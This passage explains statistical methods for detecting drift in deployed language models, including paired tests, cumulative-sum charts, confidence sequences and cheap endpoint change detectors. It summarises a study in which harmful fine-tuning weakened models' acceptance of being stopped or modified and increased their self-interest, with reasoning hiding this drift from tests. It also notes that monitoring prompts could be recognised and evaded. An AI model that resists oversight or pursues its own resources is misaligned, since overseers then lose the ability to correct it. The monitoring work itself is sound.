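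*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes using prompts for which two options for the first token of the answer are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model shifts how often it gives each one. It found such prompts for 53 of 93 endpoints and checked those endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight of them changed persistently. For one of the eight, Together AI's changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected the name of a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

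Such a check is best used to decide when to send the 500 requests, since it doesn't measure refusals or misbehaviour. It may flag a harmless change, and it will not detect a new judge or a new kind of user.

Cheap judges can play the same part within an evaluation. Li tested monitors that grade every answer with a cheap judge and pass only some to an expensive one, with a change after 300 of 1,200 answers. None of the 16 settings raised a false alarm, but savings meant missed changes:

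- Sending every answer to the expensive judge missed the change in 2% of runs, and otherwise took a median of 327 answers to detect it.
- Sending a fixed 30% missed it in 28% of runs, and a fixed 20% in half of them.
- Sending 1% or 2% until something looked wrong cost about 15% of the full price in quiet periods, but missed the change in 100% and 95% of runs.

Li describes this change as hard to detect, and triggering should do better on larger changes. Still, a change has to show up in the cheap judge's scores before it can trigger further measurement.

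Survey statisticians follow up on some negative screening results to catch cases that a brief screen misses. The UN handbook describes a planned survey of 800 orphans living with relatives, which would have required visits to about 16,000 households. Its designers would instead add one question to a health survey of 20,000 households and return for long interviews where the answer was yes. They would also return to a small share of the households that answered no, because a single question misclassifies some of them. The company should likewise schedule some full evaluations even if no alarm has gone off.

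In theory, triggered measurement can bring large gains, but under favorable conditions. *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation* (2009) finds that well-chosen trigger times can reduce average error by up to 67% compared with regular ones. The trigger in that model follows the signal itself, whereas the company sees only a rough substitute for its refusal rate. The paper also shows that an obvious rule, measuring whenever the signal has moved by a fixed amount, did worse than a good fixed timetable over a limited period.

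### The bias from measuring more when things look bad

Triggered measurement can distort the record. Suppose the true refusal rate is always 90%. Whenever a Monday reading falls below 88%, which happens about one week in six, the company sends another 200 requests and records the average of the two readings. Because the company remeasures only after low readings, the recorded figures average 90.3%. If it replaced the low reading with the new one, they would average 90.5%.

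The bias is worse for rare events. Suppose the company grades 100 conversations in each of many contexts, all with a true misbehaviour rate of 1%. If it finds no misbehaviour in a context, it stops and records 0%. If it finds any, it grades another 900 conversations and records the combined rate. The recorded rates then average 0.67%, because the extra grading corrects first results that were too high by chance but leaves the zeros in place.

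The simplest protection is to decide in advance which readings count towards which estimate. For the published average, the company should use only the scheduled batches. For today's value, it can give the Kalman filter the extra readings too, provided it leaves none out, because the decision to measure again depends only on readings that the filter already has. Dividing total cases by total conversations also removes the bias in the second example, but only because every context there has the same rate. If rates differ, the worst contexts get the most conversations, so the contexts have to be weighted by traffic again.

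### What monitoring programmes do

Published schedules vary widely, even among programmes that track similar things.

| Programme | Interval | Size of a batch | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GardenBench | Mostly daily | Just over 100 tests, run once | Fixed |
| Endpoint checks in *Token-Efficient Change Detection* | Daily | Three samples | Fixed |
| Judge monitoring for recommendation explanations | Weekly | About 300 | Fresh, tilted towards newer titles |
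| micro1's interviewing agent | About two weeks | 68 to 335 recordings | Fresh |
| US labour survey | Monthly | About 60,000 households | Three-quarters kept |

In the recommendation programme described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a model judge decides which automatically written explanations reach users. Every week, people relabel a sample of the explanations that the judge accepted, sent back for revision or dropped, with more from new titles, where drift is most likely. If the judge's labels drift from theirs, the team retunes the judge, has someone review the new rubric and keeps the old one as a fallback. During a large online test, no weekly sample triggered a retuning.

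Sampling new titles more heavily makes problems easier to find, but an unweighted average would give those titles too much influence. The weekly schedule also depends on people who can label 300 items promptly. At micro1, reviewers signed off about half of each batch a week or more after the interviews, so the results were already somewhat out of date when they arrived.

Zhang and Esposito point out that an evaluation has no value to a firm that would do the same thing whatever the result, a condition that no formula for the interval includes. At micro1, new findings arrived every two weeks, but engineers changed the production system only three times in five months. They take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though a policy of bundling changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. If the invented company can rewrite its assistant's instructions only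 once a month, weekly batches are worth their extra cost mainly when a bad reading would lead it to act sooner, such as by going back to the previous version.

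## Telling a real change from noise

Going back to the previous version is wasteful if the reading was low only by chance. Before acting, the company needs to know whether the difference between two readings is larger than noise alone would produce, how small a change its test can detect, and how often its checks raise false alarms.

### The same requests before and after

Suppose the company sends the same 200 requests to the old snapshot and then to the new one. The old one refuses 180 and the new one 168, a fall of 6 percentage points. If the company treats the two results as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of 3.3 points. The fall is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

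A paired test looks at each request's two answers. Say that both snapshots refuse 162 of the requests and neither refuses 14. Only the old snapshot refuses 18, and only the new one refuses 6. Let b and c be those last two counts and n the number of requests. The standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(24 − 0.72)/200 ≈ 2.4 points

The same fall is now 2.5 standard errors. The exact version of McNemar's test excludes the 176 requests that had the same result on both snapshots. If there has been no real change, each of the other 24 is equally likely to have switched in either direction, and the probability that 18 or more switch the same way is 2.3%.

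The test assumes the requests are independent. If several are rewordings of one question, the company should resample whole questions, for the same reason it would use clustered standard errors.

### The smallest change a test can show

A true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, because the measured change falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes the minimum detectable change 2.8 standard errors.

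| Requests on each date | Standard error of the change (points) | Minimum detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new ones | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| The same 200, sent once | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| The same 200, sent five times | 0.7 | 2.1 |

A company that prefers extra false alarms to a missed fall can ask for a 90% or 95% chance of detection, which multiplies these figures by 1.16 or 1.29. To detect a fall of 2 points, it would need about 1,060 fixed requests on each date, or about 3,530 new ones.

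### What "no change found" can mean

Suppose that after the next update the refusal rate on the 200 fixed requests falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.6. The fall is not statistically significant, but the company can't conclude that the rate is unchanged. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2.

The equivalence bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval of the change. Here the interval runs from −3.7 to +1.7 points, so the bound is ±3.7 points. Statisticians use a 90% interval because showing equivalence takes two tests, one against a large fall and one against a large rise, each at the 5% level.

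If the company cares about changes of 3 points, a bound of 3.7 is not good enough. With about 510 fixed requests, it would have an 80% chance of showing that the change is smaller than 3 points, provided the rate hasn't changed. It should choose the 3-point limit before it sees the data, because otherwise it can always find a limit that the result satisfies.

### Testing the test on models with known changes

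Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied these methods to changes he had caused himself. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. The control version of each model was trained only on correct answers. For the other versions, between 1% and 100% of the training answers were subtly harmful.

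Kaplan then tested whether the models turn down chances to expand their own resources or access (self-interest), whether they accept being stopped or modified (oversight), and whether they refuse harmful requests. The self-interest and oversight tests each had 30 questions in six wordings. The refusal test had 35 single requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A larger model judged the answers, and he calculated every interval by resampling whole questions.

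His null test compares two sets of answers from the same model to the same prompts, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. An evaluator whose intervals exclude zero more often than that in a null test has left out a source of noise.

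Kaplan found that the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' own randomness for most of the rest. Adding questions would therefore make the test more precise, while a more consistent judge would help little. Messing found that judges were the largest source of noise in a safety benchmark. The two findings are compatible because Messing measured how far judges disagree with each other, whereas Kaplan measured how often one judge disagrees with itself.

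Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge grades a model before and after a change. Fiedler's biology test showed that they may not, and a null test can't detect the problem because both sets of answers come from the same model. A second judge, from a different company, found the same pattern of drift in self-interest, which is better evidence that the drift is real.

With 30 questions, the minimum detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. The minimum was lower for Qwen with reasoning because it already gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so its answers varied little. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was between 11 and 23 points.

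#### A change that reasoning hides

The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in points, relative to the control version. Kaplan did not train Llama on the two lowest shares.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
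| Llama, which has no reasoning mode | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Qwen looked unchanged up to a harmful share of 75% when it reasoned first, but the same weights scored 30 points lower when Kaplan switched reasoning off. The setup with the smallest detectable change therefore missed the drift. A model near the top of the scale has little room to show a difference, but Kaplan points out that this explains only part of the effect, because a 30-point drift is far more than the ceiling could hide.

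In a separate run of the 75% version, the drift shrank from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points after only 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off in the middle. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, though that result is less certain.

The model did not appear to be concealing bad intentions. In fewer than 2% of replies, its reasoning favoured self-interest but its answer was acceptable. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first, and that reasoning gives its original safety training a chance to take effect. He has not tested either explanation.

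The equivalence bound for the 75% version with reasoning on was ±2.9 points. This bound is sound for that configuration, but it doesn't apply to the others or account for differences between servers. The unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the first, a shift nearly as large as the bound, although most of the difference disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies based on a misunderstanding of the question.

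An overall score would also have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the version trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. On newly written questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is expected when a large effect has been picked out from several.

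Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models and, for most harmful shares, a single training run. It is unknown whether reasoning also hides drift in larger models. Still, a company whose assistant can run with or without reasoning should send its fixed requests both ways after every update, since this only doubles the cost.

Detecting a change in a very low rate requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that an 80% chance of telling a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Several published studies report changes of that size from a handful of questions.

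### Which individual requests changed

An unchanged average can hide requests that the assistant used to refuse and now answers. To find them, the company has to send each request several times to each version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrows a method from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether one patient has improved by more than the error of the questionnaire. The reliable change index for an item is

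index = (p₂ − p₁)/S, where S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the item's scores under the old and new versions, each averaged over several runs. SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation of scores across items multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between item scores from two halves of the runs, adjusted for the full number of runs. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

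Cacioli ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on successive versions of two small models. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but the model reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably got worse on 12.7%.

Much of this movement is real. The median change among the changed questions was 0.9, or nine answers in ten, which chance would almost never produce with ten runs. But the index is too lenient for smaller changes because it uses one value of S for all questions. More than half of the questions were always right or always wrong in both versions, and their lack of noise makes S small. If a model answers a question correctly half the time under both versions, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and the index will count each of those differences as reliable.

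For example, suppose the assistant refuses a request in nine runs out of ten before an update and in six out of ten after it. With the S of 0.085 from Cacioli's Llama comparison, the index is −3.5, but an exact test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.30. With ten runs per version, refusals have to fall from ten to five for that test to find a significant change. A company that tests 200 requests this way should expect some significant results by chance, so it should rerun those requests before rewriting any instructions.

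To check against chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels. For Qwen, 254 questions got worse, below the shuffled threshold of 299. Randomly assigning the 560 changed questions to "better" or "worse" gives the same threshold, so the check probably tests only whether one direction of change dominates. The paper's counts of changed questions for the Llama pair are inconsistent, so the Qwen results are safer to use.

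Single runs are a poor substitute for the index. Cacioli compared the two for the Llama pair, using one run per question at temperature zero. According to the index, a quarter of the questions that the single runs marked as changed had not reliably changed, and the single runs missed 42% of the questions that had.

### Fifty coding tasks a day

The discussion so far concerns a single comparison, but a monitoring programme makes a new one every day or week. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 software tasks a day and combines the results by week and month. The threshold for a significant change is 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400.

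The daily threshold matches the usual formula. At a pass rate near 56%, a day's reading has a standard error of 7.0 points, and 1.96 × 7.0 is about 13.8. The same formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points for the longer periods, so those two thresholds are slightly too low. A true fall of 8 points would cross the daily threshold on only about one day in five, and the minimum detectable change for one day is 20 points. Over a week, the same fall would be significant almost nine times in ten.

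The calculation treats the baseline as exact. Suppose a tracker has a baseline of 58% and then measures 54% over 655 runs. The standard error is 1.9 points and the fall is 2.1 standard errors, which looks significant. But if the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points and the fall is only 1.5 standard errors. The baseline should have at least as many runs as the period being compared with it.

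Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests once a day at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. For the invented company, the chance over a year of weekly tests would be 93%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each needs a p-value below about 0.17%, which takes a difference of about 3.1 standard errors. This raises the minimum detectable change from 2.8 to 4.0 standard errors, or 28 points for a day of 50 coding tasks. The correction also requires the company to fix the number of tests in advance, but monitoring has no planned end.

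The same correction applies to tests of many properties on one day. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) looks for model changes by comparing features of generated text, such as sentiment and word variety, and divides the significance level by the number of features. It also uses Fisher's method, which combines weak evidence from several tests. If five independent tests each give a p-value of 0.10, none is significant at the corrected level of 0.01, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.011. The method assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same answers.

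### A running total of shortfalls

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one reading to the next. To watch for falls in the refusal rate, the company needs a baseline (90%), an allowance and an alarm limit. A common choice is half a standard error for the allowance, about 1.05 points, and four standard errors for the limit, about 8.4 points. Every Monday the company does the following:

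- Subtract the reading from the baseline to get the shortfall.
- Subtract the allowance, so that small shortfalls don't add up.
- Add the result to last week's total, and set the total to zero if it is negative.
- Raise the alarm if the total exceeds the limit.

| Monday | Reading | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | −2.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
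| 3 | 92.0% | −3.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 89.0% | −0.05 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 86.0% | 2.95 | 4.35 |
| 7 | 87.0% | 1.95 | 6.30 |
| 8 | 86.5% | 2.45 | 8.75 |

The alarm sounds on the eighth Monday, although no single reading was more than 1.9 standard errors below the baseline. The last zero, on the third Monday, gives a rough date for the start of the fall.

The next table compares the chart with a simpler rule that raises the alarm when one reading is 2.75 standard errors below the baseline. Both rules give a false alarm about once in 336 weeks.

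| True fall (points) | Average wait, single readings (weeks) | Average wait, cumulative sum (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 25 | 8 |
| 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 6.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The chart detects small, lasting drops much faster and large ones slightly slower. On a tracker with 50 coding tasks a day, it would detect an 8-point drop in about a week, with one false alarm in roughly 11 months.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the baseline and the standard error. If the company's baseline is only half a point too high, false alarms occur about every 80 weeks instead of every 336. Ignoring occasion variance also makes false alarms more frequent. If the Monday readings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points but the company uses 2.1, false alarms occur about every 120 weeks.

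### An interval that allows for every look

A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm, however good the model is. An always-valid confidence sequence limits the chance of ever raising one. It gives a new interval after each reading, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rate, however long the series runs. The company can therefore check the results every week and stop whenever it likes.

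The construction works like a bet against a claimed rate, such as 90%. A bettor starts with one unit of money and each week stakes some of it on the readings differing from 90%, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the expected amount of money stays at one unit, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the company rejects the claim. The interval contains every rate the company has not rejected.

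With bets spread over a bell curve of possible shifts, the interval after t readings extends to either side of their average by

σ × √(2(t + 1)/t² × ln(√(t + 1)/0.05))

where σ is the standard error of one reading. This version assumes that the possible shifts have a standard deviation equal to σ, and the choice affects how wide the interval is at different times but not whether it is valid.

| Mondays so far | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Always-valid interval (points) |
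|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 | ±7.8 |
| 4 | ±2.1 | ±3.3 |
| 12 | ±1.2 | ±1.9 |
| 52 | ±0.6 | ±0.9 |

After the eight Mondays in the example, the average reading is 88.4%, with an always-valid interval of ±2.3 points. The interval still contains 90%, so there is no alarm. If later readings stay at 86.5%, the interval excludes 90% on the eleventh Monday, three weeks after the cumulative sum raised its alarm. The interval is slower because the average includes the higher readings from before the fall.

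The cumulative sum suits a team that can easily check an alarm and wants to detect a fall early. The confidence sequence is better for a public claim that a company should rarely have to withdraw, such as telling a regulator that the refusal rate has fallen. In this form, both methods assume independent readings, so a disturbance that lasts several weeks makes them raise false alarms too often.

### Cheap detectors for endpoints

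The repeated-looks problem is larger for cheap tests of an endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. For each token, they averaged the values over 24 consecutive queries and over the next 24. Their test statistic is the absolute difference between these two averages, averaged across tokens.

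They collected more than 1.7 million responses. Testing each one at the 5% level would have produced about 85,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. They therefore flagged a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean and exceeded a fixed minimum.

This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, where users might expect a provider to keep serving the same files. The rule flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. There was no record to check the 37 against, so it is unknown how many were real. Lambda and Nebius, two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

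*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* detects model changes from output tokens alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are nearly tied. These prompts are most sensitive at temperature zero, where a tiny change in the model can make it output one of the two tokens every time. A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs for up to 78% of them. Prompts that work for one model seldom work for another, so the evaluator has to search again for each model.

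On a benchmark of deliberately altered models, a test using five border inputs with three samples each had a 0.9 probability of ranking an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. Running this test hourly would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best alternative that also uses only output tokens had a probability of 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

Neither detector measures whether a change matters. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the returned tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that turns tokens into text. Kaplan found the same limitation in readings of a model's internal activations. Training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its "power-seeking" reading about twice as far as the additional shift from harmful advice, but did not worsen its behaviour on the self-interest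 test.

The detectors can also miss changes that users would notice. Both use only the start of an answer, so they could miss a setting that makes a model stop writing earlier at busy times. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and keep serving the old model to whoever sends it.
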